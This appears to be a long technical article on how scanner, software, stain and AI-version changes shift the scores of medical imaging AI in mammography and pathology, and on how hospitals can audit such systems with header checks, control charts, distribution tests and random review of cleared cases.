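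Suppose healthy patients' scores are normally distributed with a mean of 0, and diseased patients' scores with a mean of 3, both with a standard deviation of 1. The system clears patients who score below 1, flags those who score above 2 and abstains on the rest. A new scanner then lowers every score by 0.5. The table gives the expected results for 100,000 patients, 1% of whom have the disease.

| AI outcome | Diseased, before | Diseased, after | Healthy, before | Healthy, after |
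|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared | 23 | 67 | 83,293 | 92,386 |
| No-call | 136 | 242 | 13,455 | 5,999 |
| Flagged | 841 | 691 | 2,252 | 615 |

The system now clears 6.7% of diseased patients, up from 2.3%. The no-call rate among healthy patients falls from 13.6% to 6.1%, and because nearly everyone is healthy, the overall no-call rate also falls by more than half. The system flags 150 fewer diseased patients, but the abstention band catches part of the damage, since no-calls among diseased patients rise by 106 and clearances by 44. The total number of no-calls hides that rise because it drops by more than 7,000.

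Most of the figures a hospital would watch improve. Coverage rises from 86.4% to 93.8%, and the positive predictive value of a flag rises from 27% to 53%. Selective risk falls from 2.6% to 0.7%, because the system raises 1,637 fewer false alarms and misses only 44 more patients. Negative predictive value falls slightly, from 99.97% to 99.93%. The no-call rate can therefore fall while harm rises, and a policy that sets only a maximum no-call rate would not detect the added harm.

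The AUC stays at 0.983 because it depends only on the order of the scores, which doesn't change when 0.5 is subtracted from all of them. For these distributions it equals Φ(3/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and 3 is the gap between the two averages. If only half the patients go through the new scanner, the AUC for all patients combined drops slightly, to 0.980. Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026), in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, warn that two systems with identical AUCs can behave very differently at the operating point that matters.

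If the scores rose by 0.5 instead, the system would clear only 0.6% of diseased patients. Among healthy patients, it would flag three times as many and abstain on 24.2%, and staff would probably notice the extra work within days. A fall in scores reduces their work, so they have no reason to complain.

### A software upgrade in Aberdeen

De Vries and colleagues found a rise of this kind in the breast screening service for Grampian, the region around Aberdeen. They ran Mia, a commercial AI tool from Kheiron Medical Technologies, on 55,916 past examinations. Five Hologic Selenia Dimensions X-ray units had taken the images. Kheiron had calibrated Mia on an older Hologic model but had not evaluated it on this one.

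Mia gives each examination a score from 0 to 1, and Kheiron's preset threshold for recalling a woman was 0.1117. At that threshold, Mia would have recalled 48.3% of the women in the test set of 45,444 examinations, whereas the service had recalled 5.0% of all the women screened. Mia still ranked the examinations well, with an AUC of 0.95 on the full dataset, but the threshold was too low for these images.

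The researchers gave Kheiron 16,204 local examinations, which the company used to calculate a new threshold of 0.2938. They then found that each unit's recall rate jumped and stayed high. Technical data in the image file headers showed that each jump coincided with an upgrade of the unit's own software from version 1.7 to 1.8. Monthly recall rates ranged from 8.3% to 13.2% under version 1.7 and from 23.8% to 38.6% under version 1.8.

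The AI itself had not changed, since one version of Mia scored every image. Four units received the upgrade at different times, and each jumped at its own upgrade, so a change in the women attending is an unlikely explanation. The upgrade included several enhancements that may have altered the images, but the study does not isolate the one responsible. Human readers had no trouble with the new images. After the upgrade, the first reader's sensitivity went from 85.4% to 87.9% and specificity from 95.1% to 95.6%.

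Kheiron then set a separate threshold for each software version, 0.2712 for images from version 1.7 and 0.4319 for those from version 1.8. The upgraded units had found so few cancers that the researchers had to supply 35 more to make the second threshold more reliable. With both thresholds, the recall rate on the test set fell to 13.0% and sensitivity fell from 98.3% to 91.4%. Mia would have recalled 277 of the 303 screen-detected cancers, compared with 261 recalled by the first reader. Recall rates still ranged from 11.9% to 15.5% across units, so matching thresholds to software versions did not remove every difference.

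Mia kept scoring images from the upgraded units, and the pattern of recall rates exposed the problem. A simple usability check could have caught it at the first image by comparing the software version in the header with a list of tested versions. If the upgrade had lowered the scores, Mia's recall rate would have moved closer to the human rate, and the service might have mistaken that for an improvement.

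### One threshold on three mammography devices

Scores were lower on one device in a Swiss screening programme. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) ran iCAD's ProFound AI, a commercial product that scores each examination from 0 to 100, on 22,673 examinations from six sites. They chose the thresholds that maximised Youden's J, first for all devices together and then for each one.

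| | Siemens | GE | Philips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 11,773 | 5,136 | 5,764 |
| Median score, all examinations | 10 | 8 | 3 |
| Median score, cancers found at screening | 75 | 74 | 28 |
| Flagged at the shared threshold of 23 | 23.5% | 22.7% | 5.0% |
| Sensitivity at the shared threshold | 90.5% | 90.5% | 65.7% |
| The device's own threshold | 37 | 30 | 16 |
| Flagged at its own threshold | 12.9% | 17.2% | 8.4% |
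| Sensitivity at its own threshold | 87.8% | 90.5% | 77.1% |

Of the 16 screen-detected cancers that the AI missed at the shared threshold, 12 were on Philips images, which made up only a quarter of all images. A manager looking only at workload would still have preferred the Philips device, because the AI flagged 5.0% of its examinations.

Lowering the Philips threshold to 16 caught 4 of the 12 missed cancers. Of 35 cancers, including those diagnosed within a year, the AI still missed 8 and the radiologists had missed 2. Blum and colleagues conclude that a programme may have to stop using the AI on such a device. Their figures leave some doubt. With each device at its own threshold, the average of sensitivity and specificity was 84.6% for Philips and 87.7% for Siemens, and with so few cancers that gap could easily be chance. Part of the low sensitivity arises because the threshold was chosen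 with Youden's J, which gave one that flags fewer Philips examinations. A still lower threshold might catch more cancers but would also flag more examinations.

Each device also served different women. After adjustment for age, breast density and other characteristics, the average Philips score was still about 10 points below the others, so differences between the women are unlikely to explain the gap. According to an iCAD executive, the training images came mostly from Siemens, GE and Hologic devices. The researchers chose and tested the thresholds on the same examinations, so the thresholds need to be confirmed on new ones.

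The software's compatibility check did not reveal that scores differed between devices. Blum and colleagues had to exclude 4,256 examinations from another site because its device was incompatible with the AI until September 2023. The AI accepted the Philips images, for which it had a licence, and gave about two thirds of them a score of 4 or less. A rule that measures certainty by distance from the threshold would have treated these low scores as among the surest normal results in the programme. The radiologists and the programme did not know about the difference beforehand.

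### A new AI version on the same images

Updating the AI can also change the scores. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares versions 1.7 and 2.1 of Transpara on 117,709 Norwegian examinations, all taken on the same model of Siemens machine. Transpara scores each examination from 1 to 10, with 10 meaning high risk.

The new version was better overall. Its AUC rose from 0.908 to 0.928 for cancers found at screening and interval cancers (those diagnosed between screening rounds) combined. The share of cancers found at screening that scored 10 rose from 87.1% to 93.5%, while the share of all examinations with that score rose only from 10.1% to 10.7%.

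Of the 737 cancers found at screening, 58 rose to a score of 10, but 11 dropped below it. Both radiologists had recorded at least intermediate suspicion for 3 of those 11. Among the 200 interval cancers, 23 rose to 10 and 24 dropped below it, so the total with a score of 10 changed only from 90 to 89. The flip rate is the share of cases whose AI outcome differs before and after a change. For these interval cancers it was 23.5%, counting only moves into or out of the high-risk group.

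The effect on a clearing rule depends on where the threshold lies. The published score counts allow a comparison of three possible rules.

| Scores the AI would clear | Share of examinations, version 1.7 | Share of examinations, version 2.1 | Cancers cleared, version 1.7 | Cancers cleared, version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 12.2% | 9.0% | 14 | 2 |
| 1 and 2 | 17.2% | 18.1% | 15 | 17 |
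| 1 to 7 | 68.1% | 68.4% | 93 | 77 |

A programme that clears only scores of 1 would miss far fewer cancers after the update but would have more examinations to read. One that clears scores of 1 and 2 would miss no fewer cancers in total. It would clear fewer of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening (1 instead of 5) but more interval cancers (16 instead of 10). These counts are small, but they show that a higher AUC does not make every old threshold safer.

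The new version also gave the top score of 10 to more of the 3,071 women whom radiologists had recalled without finding cancer, 963 compared with 774 before. If radiologists followed the AI, false alarms could rise, though the study could not measure that. Image checks cannot detect a change of AI version, because the image stays the same. The hospital needs to record which version produced each result and compare old and new scores for the same cases.

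### From tissue to pixels

Dammak, Caputo and colleagues (2026) explain in *Decoding (digital) histopathology* that each step in preparing and scanning a microscope slide affects the image.

Technicians first fix the tissue in formaldehyde, which links its proteins together and stops it from decaying. Too little fixation distorts the cells, and too much can complicate preparation and later tests. Technicians then embed the tissue in wax and cut it into sections, typically 2 to 5 micrometres thick. In a thick section, nuclei overlap and fine detail disappears.

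Section thickness also changes colour, because the light passing through stained tissue falls exponentially as the section gets thicker. If part of a 4-micrometre section lets through 50% of the light at some wavelength, the same tissue cut at 5 micrometres lets through 0.5^(5/4), or 42%. The thicker section therefore looks more heavily stained in the image the AI receives, although the laboratory has used the same stain for the same time.

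The usual stain combines haematoxylin, which turns nuclei blue-purple, with eosin, which turns most other tissue pink. Its appearance varies with the manufacturer, composition and protocol, according to *Staining normalization in histopathology*. Automated staining machines reduce this variation but do not eliminate it, so colours can drift even within one laboratory.

Images also vary between scanners, because the lens limits how much detail an image can hold and the sensor determines how much tissue each pixel covers. Two scanners advertised as 40× can record 0.25 and 0.5 micrometres per pixel, so a nucleus 8 micrometres wide spans 32 pixels in one image and 16 in the other. Some scanners photograph the slide in squares and stitch them together, which can leave a seam that cuts a cell in two or that an AI mistakes for an edge in the tissue.

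*Automatic grading of HER2 immunohistochemical whole-slide images* compares images from three scanners for a test in which the strength of a brown stain helps decide the grade. One scanner produced warm colours and brown so dense that strongly stained areas tended to reach the limit of what the pixels can record. Another produced cooler colours and weaker brown, and the third added background noise. These differences generally do not interfere with a pathologist's reading.

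Software then processes the colours. A slide file may include a colour profile, which converts the scanner's colour values to standard ones. If the hospital's viewer applies the profile but the AI does not, the pathologist and the AI work from different colours. Finally, the image is compressed, because a large slide can exceed 10 gigabytes. Scanner makers use different compression schemes, and *Pre-analytical reporting in AI-assisted cervical cytology* notes that saving parts of a slide as JPEG files adds distortions that depend on the quality setting.

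Dammak and colleagues point out that a pathologist who receives a poor slide can usually ask for a new one, while an algorithm has to work with the file it gets. Abstaining is the closest an algorithm can come to asking for a new slide, but it helps only if one of the checks responds to the change in stain, scanner or software.

### The same tissue under different conditions

The clearest experiments scan the same slides more than once, so differences in the scores can't come from the patients or the tissue. *Deep Learning Predicts EGFR Mutation Status from Histology Images* reports an experiment of this kind that used a fixed cut-off. The model estimates from an ordinary stained slide whether a lung cancer has a mutation in the EGFR gene, which affects the choice of drugs. Researchers imaged 323 specimens under seven conditions, using six scanners, one of them at two magnifications.

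Predictions from five of the six scanners agreed in 90.4% of cases, and in the other 31 or so, the prediction depended on the scanner. Changing only the magnification on a single scanner reversed the prediction for 7.1% of specimens, or about 23. Yet the scores from different scanners correlated well, with coefficients from 0.867 to 0.951. Two scanners whose scores always differ by the same amount are perfectly correlated, so correlation, like AUC, does not detect that difference.

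The average difference between two scores for the same slide is more informative for setting a threshold than the correlation between scanners. *UWarp* (2025) measured both for 50 slides scanned on five scanners, using a model that predicts how breast tumours will respond to chemotherapy. Some pairs of scanners agreed better than others, and the 3DHistech scanner had the lowest overall correlation with the rest. A successful switch to one new scanner is therefore weak evidence that a switch to another will succeed.

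A buyer is more likely to see figures like those in *Real-world deployment of a fine-tuned pathology foundation model*, where a model for detecting a lung cancer biomarker had AUCs of 0.870, 0.877 and 0.884 on slides from one hospital system scanned with three makes of scanner. These AUCs show that the model still ranked the slides well, but not whether a threshold set on one scanner would hold on the others. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) cites a controlled study of identical slides in which AUC stayed largely stable while the calibration of the probabilities shifted with the scanner. Using a larger model or more training data did not reliably prevent this shift.

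Some models perform about equally well across scanners. In *Generalisation of automatic tumour segmentation in histopathological whole-slide images*, software outlined tumours on slides scanned with five scanners, and its average overlap with the reference outlines stayed between 82.9% and 84.6%. Outlining a large tumour may depend less on fine detail than predicting a mutation does.

The choice of model also matters. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* tested several foundation models, large networks that supply image features for other software to build on. The researchers scanned 112 cases of sarcomas and similar-looking conditions, all stained at one hospital, on three scanners. When they trained a classifier on images from one make of scanner and tested it on images from another, accuracy dropped noticeably with four of the models, including Virchow and CONCH-v1.5, but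 not with TITAN or UNI-v2.

Changing the stain can reduce performance far more. *Impact of Stain Variation and Color Normalization for Prognostic Predictions in Pathology* (2024) describes a model that used slides of early lung cancers to predict whether the disease would spread. The researchers cut neighbouring sections from the same tissue blocks and had the same laboratory stain them at a different time. The AUC was between 0.74 and 0.81 when the model was trained and tested on the same batch of slides. It fell to between 0.52 and 0.53, barely better than guessing, when the model was trained on one batch and tested on the other, and digital colour correction did not help.

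The scores did not shift uniformly, and no new threshold could have fixed the drop. The model had probably learned features specific to one batch. Neighbouring sections are not identical, but they are only a fraction of a hair's width apart, so differences in the tissue are unlikely to explain such a large drop.

Recutting a tissue block changes section thickness, stain and colour together, so it is hard to tell which of them caused a drop in performance. In *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation*, Schoenpflug, van den Berg and colleagues (2026) propose simulating known, measurable changes in staining instead, so that a laboratory can link a drop to a particular property of the stain.

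Experienced developers can misjudge which changes matter. Albert (2026), in the pathology magazine CAP Today, describes an attempt at Duke University to use an algorithm that finds glomeruli, the kidney's filtering units, in frozen sections from donor kidneys. The training images came from one Aperio scanner, but the frozen-section laboratory used another. William Jeck, a pathologist at Duke, had expected the many artefacts in frozen sections to matter much more than the scanner. He told the magazine that he was completely wrong and that performance "took a big hit". The article gives no figures.

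Scanner changes also affect models outside pathology. *The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance* (2024) compared scanners across several kinds of medical imaging and found a loss of performance in 11 of 14 settings. The average loss was largest for MRI, moderate for X-rays and minimal for CT. The researchers suspect that image features depend less on scanner settings in CT. CT values do have a common physical scale, fixed by water and air, which MRI brightness lacks.

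### Whether the system's own checks notice

A familiarity check should be good at recognising a new scanner. *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (2025) averaged the features of each slide and plotted them on a map. For each foundation model tested, slides grouped together by scanner, and images of the same specimen from different scanners lay apart. However, the check also has to distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones.

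*Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) helps explain why this is difficult. In one widely used model, features from different scanners formed clouds of similar shape in different places, as if each scanner had added a roughly constant offset. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of the features, *s* = w·z + *b*, where z is the list of features, w the weights and *b* a constant. If a new scanner adds an offset δ to the features of every slide, every score changes by w·δ. In the invented example, this shift is −0.5.

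The Mahalanobis distance increases with the size of the offset, whether or not the offset affects the score. Suppose there are 100 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1. The squared distance of a healthy case from the centre of the healthy cluster then averages 100, with a standard deviation of about 14. An offset of 0.5 in the one direction that determines the score raises the average to only 100.25. This offset nearly triples the number of missed patients, but the change in distance is too small for any cut-off on individual slides to detect. An offset of 3 in each of 20 features that have no effect on the score raises the average to 280. The system would then abstain on almost every slide, although the scores were as good as before.

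Aubreville (2021), in *Quantifying the Scanner-Induced Domain Gap in Mitosis Detection*, found a similar mismatch in real images, using models trained to find dividing cells in breast cancer. The models were scored by F1, which combines the share of dividing cells found with the share of detections that are correct. F1 averaged 0.683 when the training and test images came from the same scanner and 0.325 when the training images came from a single other scanner. This drop was not reflected in a standard measure of how far apart two sets of images are, which is based on how easily a classifier can tell them apart.

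Quality control software can perform worse under the same shift it is meant to detect. *Deep Learning-Based Fixation Type Prediction for Quality Assurance in Digital Pathology* (2026) tested a model that identifies how a laboratory fixed the tissue.

| Source of the slides | Scanner | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital that supplied the training data | Leica GT 450 DX | 89% | 0.94 |
| Public TCGA collection | Leica AT2 | 81% | 0.88 |
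| Augsburg | Philips UFS | 56% | 0.72 |
| Regensburg | 3DHISTECH P1000 | 50% | 0.72 |

The sites differ in more than their scanners, so the scanner may not account for the whole decline. The AUC of 0.72 means the model could still rank the Regensburg slides to some extent, but its yes-or-no answers were right only half the time. Its ranking had worsened, and its threshold probably no longer suited these slides. A laboratory that replaces its scanner therefore has to retest its quality checks as well as its diagnostic AI.

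Uncertainty checks have a mixed record. A direct test would rescan the same slides and see whether the model's uncertainty rises when its answer changes, but such tests are hard to find. The closest evidence comes from testing models on a different collection of slides. *Uncertainty Estimation in Pathology Foundation Models via Deep Mutual Learning* (2026) trained models on one collection of lymph node slides and tested them on another. A single model's uncertainty did not always separate right answers from wrong ones, but an ensemble's uncertainty still indicated likely errors. The conformal method that Olsson and colleagues used on prostate biopsies also exceeded its error limit on a different scanner.

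All these checks apply to one case at a time, but a small shift is easier to see across many cases. In the invented example, a fall of 0.5 is half a standard deviation for a single patient, which is well within ordinary variation. The average score of 100 patients normally varies by about 0.1, so the same fall stands out. A change in the mix of patients can also move the average, and the hospital has to rule that out before it attributes the fall to the scanner.

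## Auditing the policy in routine use

A hospital can spot a small shift in scores by looking at many cases together, but only if it collects the figures while the AI is in use. According to *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, monitoring often depends on informal user feedback, retrospective audits and adverse event reports. These methods can miss a problem or find it late, and some useful figures are available much sooner.

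| Figure | When the hospital has it | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Device model and software version in the image header | Before the AI scores the image | Equipment or software nobody has tested with the AI |
| No-call rate, with reasons | Days to weeks | Poor images, unfamiliar images, or scores moving into or out of the abstention band |
| Flag rate and score distribution | Days to weeks | Scores drifting up or down |
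| Disagreements between the AI and human readers | When the reader reports | Possible errors on cases that humans read |
| Positive predictive value | After biopsy or further tests | More false alarms among flagged cases |
| Missed disease, sensitivity and negative predictive value | Months to years | Patients the AI wrongly cleared |

The last row takes longest to complete because a missed cancer may stay hidden until the next screening round. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues followed British women for up to 39 months to count such cancers (*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, 2026).

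### Header checks and the change log

The header check described earlier can make the AI abstain on any combination of device and software version that the policy doesn't list, but some changes don't appear in the header. An engineer can alter a processing setting without changing the version number, and a slide file usually doesn't record a new batch of stain. Staff have to log these changes, with the date and time, the device, the old and new versions or settings, and the first case affected.

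UK hospitals already have to keep part of this record. The Royal College of Radiologists (2026) explains in *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* that hospitals have been required since October 2024 to keep an inventory of software that helps interpret images made with ionising radiation. The inventory must give the current version and the year of its installation. The year is too coarse for tracing a fault, because if the flag rate jumps on 12 March, the hospital needs to know whether the update came on the 11th or the 20th. Because the inventory is for software that helps interpret images, it may also leave out the acquisition software on the X-ray unit.

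The guidance describes an internal audit done after a new version of an AI tool for measuring lung nodules went live. The audit compared the old and new versions on the same scans. They disagreed on the number of nodules in 80% of cases, and in about 20% of patients their size measurements differed enough to alter follow-up.

### A control chart with numbers

A control chart plots a rate over time and raises an alarm when the rate moves further from its usual level than chance normally would. If the usual rate is *p* and the hospital has *n* cases a month, the usual limits are three standard deviations, or "three sigma", either side of *p*:

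*p* ± 3√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

For an X-ray unit with 332 examinations a month and a flag rate of 11%, the standard deviation is √(0.11 × 0.89/332), or 1.72 percentage points. Limits set three standard deviations from the expected rate are therefore 5.8% and 16.2%. The lowest monthly rate after the Aberdeen software upgrade that de Vries and colleagues studied was 23.8%, which in this unit would mean 79 flagged examinations instead of the expected 37. That rate is far above the upper limit, so a chart like this should have raised an alarm within a month.

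A monthly chart crosses one of its limits by chance about once in 370 months. A service with five X-ray units and four charts for each would get a false alarm about every year and a half, which is tolerable. The usual rate should come from the period when the hospital tested the policy. If staff recalculate it every month, a slow drift will move the limits along with the rate.

A policy needs a lower limit on the no-call rate at least as much as an upper one. In the earlier invented example, a new scanner lowered every score by half a standard deviation and nearly tripled the number of diseased patients cleared. The flag rate fell from 3.1% to 1.3%, but with 332 cases a month, the lower limit for flags is 0.2%, so a chart of flags would almost never raise an alarm. The no-call rate fell from 13.6% to 6.2%, below its lower limit of 8.0%, and a chart of no-calls would have about a 90% chance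 of detecting the change in the first month.

A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, is better suited to small, lasting changes because it adds up the excess from month to month. Suppose the flag rate rises from 11% to 14% and stays there. The ordinary chart has only about a one-in-eight chance of raising an alarm each month. A CUSUM might subtract an allowance of 0.9 points from each month's excess over 11%, add the result to a running total that can't go below zero, and raise an alarm when the total exceeds 8.6 points. At a steady 14%, the total grows by 2.1 points a month and triggers an alarm in the fifth month.

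Kelly and colleagues used the flag rate as an early warning when they ran Google's mammography AI at 12 London sites without letting it influence care. They had set the thresholds on examinations from about eight years earlier. After about two weeks, the AI was recalling 11.3% of women at one screening service, where the first human reader recalled 3.8%, and 12.3% at the other, where the reader recalled 5.3%. Both rates exceeded the researchers' limit of 2 percentage points above the reader. The AUC for individual breasts did not reveal the problem, because it was 0.98 on both the old and the new examinations. Recall rates also varied widely from week to week, which the researchers warn makes drift hard to detect.

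### Why missed disease escapes the chart

Among 1,000 women screened, about 8 have cancer. If the AI's sensitivity falls from 91% to 80%, it detects an average of 6.4 of these cancers instead of 7.3. It then misses more than twice as many cancers, but detections fall by less than one per 1,000 women. Chance alone typically moves the number of detections by 2.7 in either direction.

The same three-sigma rule gives the number of examinations needed for the fall in sensitivity to show on the chart. The fall removes about 12% of the *D* detections the programme expects, and the standard deviation of that count is roughly √*D*. Setting 0.12*D* equal to 3√*D* gives about 620 detections, or 85,000 examinations. The X-ray unit with 332 examinations a month would need 21 years to reach that number, and even then the chart would have only about an even chance of raising an alarm.

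Counting missed cancers directly requires far fewer examinations, about 8,400 by the same calculation, because missed cancers rise from 0.7 to 1.6 per 1,000 women. But the hospital then has to wait for those cancers to come to light, which may take until the next screening round.

Disagreements with human readers provide evidence sooner on any case that a human reads. In an example from the Royal College of Radiologists, the AI and radiologists disagree on 3% of cases of pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) in one audit and 8% in the next, which prompts a review of the affected cases and closer monitoring. The guidance leaves the sample size to each department. A rise from 3% to 8% could easily be chance if each audit covers 100 cases, but it almost certainly isn't if each covers 500.

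### Comparing whole score distributions

A flag rate uses only one point on the score scale, but a hospital can check the whole scale by comparing this month's scores with those from the period when it tested the policy. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test calculates the share of cases at or below each possible score in each period, then takes the largest gap between the two shares. With 332 new cases and a much larger reference, chance alone produces a gap above 0.075 in about 5% of months. If every score fell by half a standard deviation, the gap would be about 0.20.

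The choice of measure can determine whether the test detects a shift. In *Monitoring Methodology for an AI Tool for Breast Cancer Screening* (2023), Aguilar, Pacilè and colleagues, all employees of the vendor Therapixel, compared the scores at four American centres with a reference distribution, using 36,581 results. The correlation between the two distributions ranged from 0.975 to 0.998, and they concluded that the AI was behaving as expected.

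That method could reveal a gross malfunction, but it is too insensitive to protect a threshold. In an invented reference distribution, scores from 1 to 10 account for 30%, 20%, 14%, 10%, 8%, 6%, 5%, 3%, 2% and 2% of examinations. If one percentage point moves from each of scores 8, 9 and 10 to score 1, the share scoring 8 or more falls from 7% to 4%. The correlation with the reference is still 0.999, higher than at any of the four centres.

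Some systems monitor the images as well as the scores. *CheXstray* (Soin, 2022) describes a system for chest X-rays that combines the technical data stored with each image, numerical summaries of the pixels and the AI's outputs. On two public collections, its drift measure correlated with measures that used the true diagnoses. This suggests that a hospital can get useful warnings before outcomes are known, though the correlation doesn't show how many harmful shifts the system would miss.

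### One chart per device, and changes in patient mix

Combining devices in one chart can hide a fault. In the older examinations that Kelly and colleagues studied, the AI recalled 6.3% of 77,840 women imaged on one Hologic model and 10.9% of 4,692 women imaged on a newer one. The combined recall rate was 6.6%, so a shared chart would barely have moved when the newer units arrived.

*Agent-Based Output Drift Detection for Breast Cancer Response Prediction* (2025) compared separate drift monitors for each site with one central monitor in a simulated group of hospitals. The monitored model predicts how breast cancers will respond to treatment. Every version with separate monitors detected drift better than the central one, with F1 scores 1.4% to 10.3% higher. When the sites had no reference data of their own, the best version reached an F1 of 74.3%, so it still missed some shifts or raised some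 false alarms.

Splitting the data leaves each chart with fewer cases and wider limits. With 100 examinations a month instead of 332, the upper limit for a flag rate of 11% rises from 16.2% to 20.4%. Small sites may have to use a CUSUM chart or combine several months.

A change in the mix of patients can also set off an alarm. Suppose the AI flags 8% of routine patients and 23% of those referred by a specialist clinic. If 20% of patients are referred, the overall flag rate is 11%. If a backlog at the clinic raises that share to 60% for a month, the flag rate reaches 17% and crosses the limit, although the AI treats each group exactly as before. The hospital can check for this by applying each group's new flag rate to the usual mix of patients, which here still gives 11% (0.8 × 8% + 0.2 × 23%). It can also compare devices that serve the same population, because a change in the patients should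 affect all the devices, while a software upgrade on one should affect only that one.

The human recall rate is an unreliable benchmark when the mix of first-time and returning attenders changes. In the data from Kelly and colleagues, the first human reader recalled 11.8% of women attending for the first time and, by calculation, about 4.5% of the others. The AI recalled 7.1% and about 6.4%, respectively. If first-time attenders made up half the women one month, the human rate would rise from 5.5% to about 8%, while the AI's would barely change. The AI would then seem to have become more selective than the reader.

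An alarm caused by a change in the patient population may still need action, because higher prevalence raises the disease rate among cleared cases.

### Reviewing cleared cases at random

Hospitals usually find reporting errors through discrepancy audits, which compare one radiologist's report with another's. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* points out that these audits are impossible when the AI clears an X-ray and no radiologist reports it. It suggests that radiologists report a random sample of the X-rays that the AI called normal. Incident reports are not enough, because staff report few of the problems they have with medical devices.

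The number of reviews depends on the miss rate that the hospital will accept. If a share *m* of cleared cases has the disease, the chance of finding none in *n* random reviews is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, that chance must be at most 5%, which gives

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *m*), or roughly 3/*m*

A programme is more likely to start from the share of all cancers it can accept the AI clearing. If that share is *s*, the prevalence is π and the AI clears a share *c* of all examinations, then the highest acceptable cancer rate among cleared examinations is *m* = π*s*/*c*. If the prevalence is 0.8%, the AI clears 60% of examinations and the programme accepts it clearing at most 5% of cancers, *m* is 0.008 × 0.05/0.6, or 1 in 1,500. To support a claim that the rate is no higher than this, the programme needs to review about 4,500 cleared examinations and find no cancer. If it finds one, it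 needs about 7,100 reviews in total to support the same claim. It should decide in advance which of the two plans to follow.

A good system can fail this test by bad luck. In PRAIM, radiologists found cancer in about 1 in 7,700 of the examinations that the AI had tagged normal. At that rate, 4,500 reviews would turn up at least one cancer 44% of the time. Planning for 7,100 reviews and allowing one cancer reduces the chance of failure to about 24%.

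For a programme with 100,000 examinations a year, 4,500 reviews are 7.5% of the 60,000 it clears. The X-ray unit with 332 examinations a month clears about 200 of them, so it would need nearly two years to reach 4,500 reviews even if radiologists reviewed every cleared examination. Random review can establish the miss rate for a large programme, but for a single device the hospital must rely mainly on header checks and charts of scores.

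The reviewers shouldn't know that the AI has cleared a case, or they may look less carefully. The simplest way to hide this is to mix the sampled cases into the ordinary worklist. Reviewers also miss some cancers. If they recognise only 80% of the cancers among the cleared cases, the programme needs about 5,600 clean reviews instead of 4,500. The programme can also review extra cases with scores just below the threshold, where misses are probably more common, but it has to keep these out of the calculation because they are not a random sample.

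### Who gets the no-calls

An acceptable overall no-call rate can hide a large gap between groups. If the AI makes no call for 8% of 9,000 women and 28% of another 1,000, the overall rate is 10%. Where no-call cases take longer to be read, women in the smaller group are three and a half times as likely to face that delay.

Some gaps come from the AI's rules. The Google system in the study by Kelly and colleagues did not process examinations with more than the four standard views, or any examinations of women with breast implants. Larger breasts often need extra views, so women with larger breasts would get more no-calls however well the software read their images. Two people would still read those examinations, which is safe, but the women would not benefit from a faster result.

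The Royal College of Radiologists describes a hypothetical hospital that uses AI to move abnormal head CT scans to the top of the worklist. The software is not approved for children. When a child with a bleed in the skull is scanned, the radiographer sees the abnormality but assumes that the AI will prioritise it, and the radiologist finds the scan several hours later. In effect, every child gets a no-call, and nobody has decided what should happen next. The hospital then moves all children's head scans to the top of the list automatically.

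Measuring sensitivity for each group takes thousands of examinations per group. Kelly and colleagues estimate that 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers per group would keep the margin of error within 5 percentage points. They estimate that finding that many would take 10,000 to 15,000 examinations, but at their own study's rate of 7.6 such cancers per 1,000 women it would take about 20,000 to 26,000. Their group of 1,132 women of mixed ethnicity had only 21 cancers of any kind, too few to support a conclusion.

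Comparing no-call rates between groups takes far fewer cases than comparing missed cancers. In a group of 1,132 women, a no-call rate of 10% has a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points, so a gap of 3 points would be detectable. A hospital can therefore audit no-calls by group within months, long before it can do the same for missed cancers.

| What to report for each group at each site | Why |
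|---|---|
| Number of cases, including those with no group recorded | Missing data can hide a gap, and ethnicity records are often incomplete |
| Cleared, flagged and no-call cases, later split by diagnosis | Readers can apply whichever counting rule fits the use |
| Reasons for the no-calls | Blurred images, excluded patients and uncertain scores need different remedies |
| Median and longest wait for a human reading | The wait shows what a no-call costs the patient |
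| Cleared cases reviewed, and disease found | A low no-call rate could mean that the AI is clearing cases it should decline |
| Device and software version | A group may have more no-calls because of the equipment at its local site |

If the AI is less reliable for one group, it should abstain more often for that group. Forcing equal no-call rates across groups would mean clearing or flagging cases that the AI cannot classify reliably. The hospital should fix the cause of the lower reliability where it can and make sure that the extra no-call cases don't wait longer.

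### ATMON and the first certificate for clearing mammograms alone

In September 2026, Vara announced European certification for "autonomous triage" in organised breast screening. When its software classifies an examination as clearly normal, it may report the examination without a radiologist reading it. At least one radiologist reads every other examination. According to MedTech Dive, the product is in Class IIb, a medium-to-high-risk class under the EU's medical device rules.

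Vara attributes the certification largely to a monitoring system called ATMON (Autonomous-Triage Monitoring). Vara says ATMON sets and monitors a separate operating point for each site and tracks changes in mammography hardware, system health and daily performance signals. In a longer post, Vara also lists cancer detection and recall rates. If any of these moves outside defined limits, ATMON returns the site to full reading by radiologists.

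The design addresses several of the problems above. A separate operating point avoids using one threshold on devices that produce different scores, and an automatic return to human reading doesn't depend on a busy manager's willingness to stop the AI. But neither of Vara's accounts gives the limits, how quickly ATMON reacts or the number of false stops. Both mention changes in hardware, whereas the jump in Aberdeen came from a software upgrade. A jump that large should show up in the daily signals, but a smaller one might not.

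Cancer detection rates will reveal problems slowly. If Vara's figure of more than 250,000 screenings a month is right, all its sites together would reach 85,000 examinations in about ten days, enough for a 50% chance of detecting a fall in sensitivity from 91% to 80% at every site. A fault on one X-ray unit would have too small an effect on that total to notice. Neither account mentions random human review of cleared examinations, which would give more direct evidence of missed cancers.

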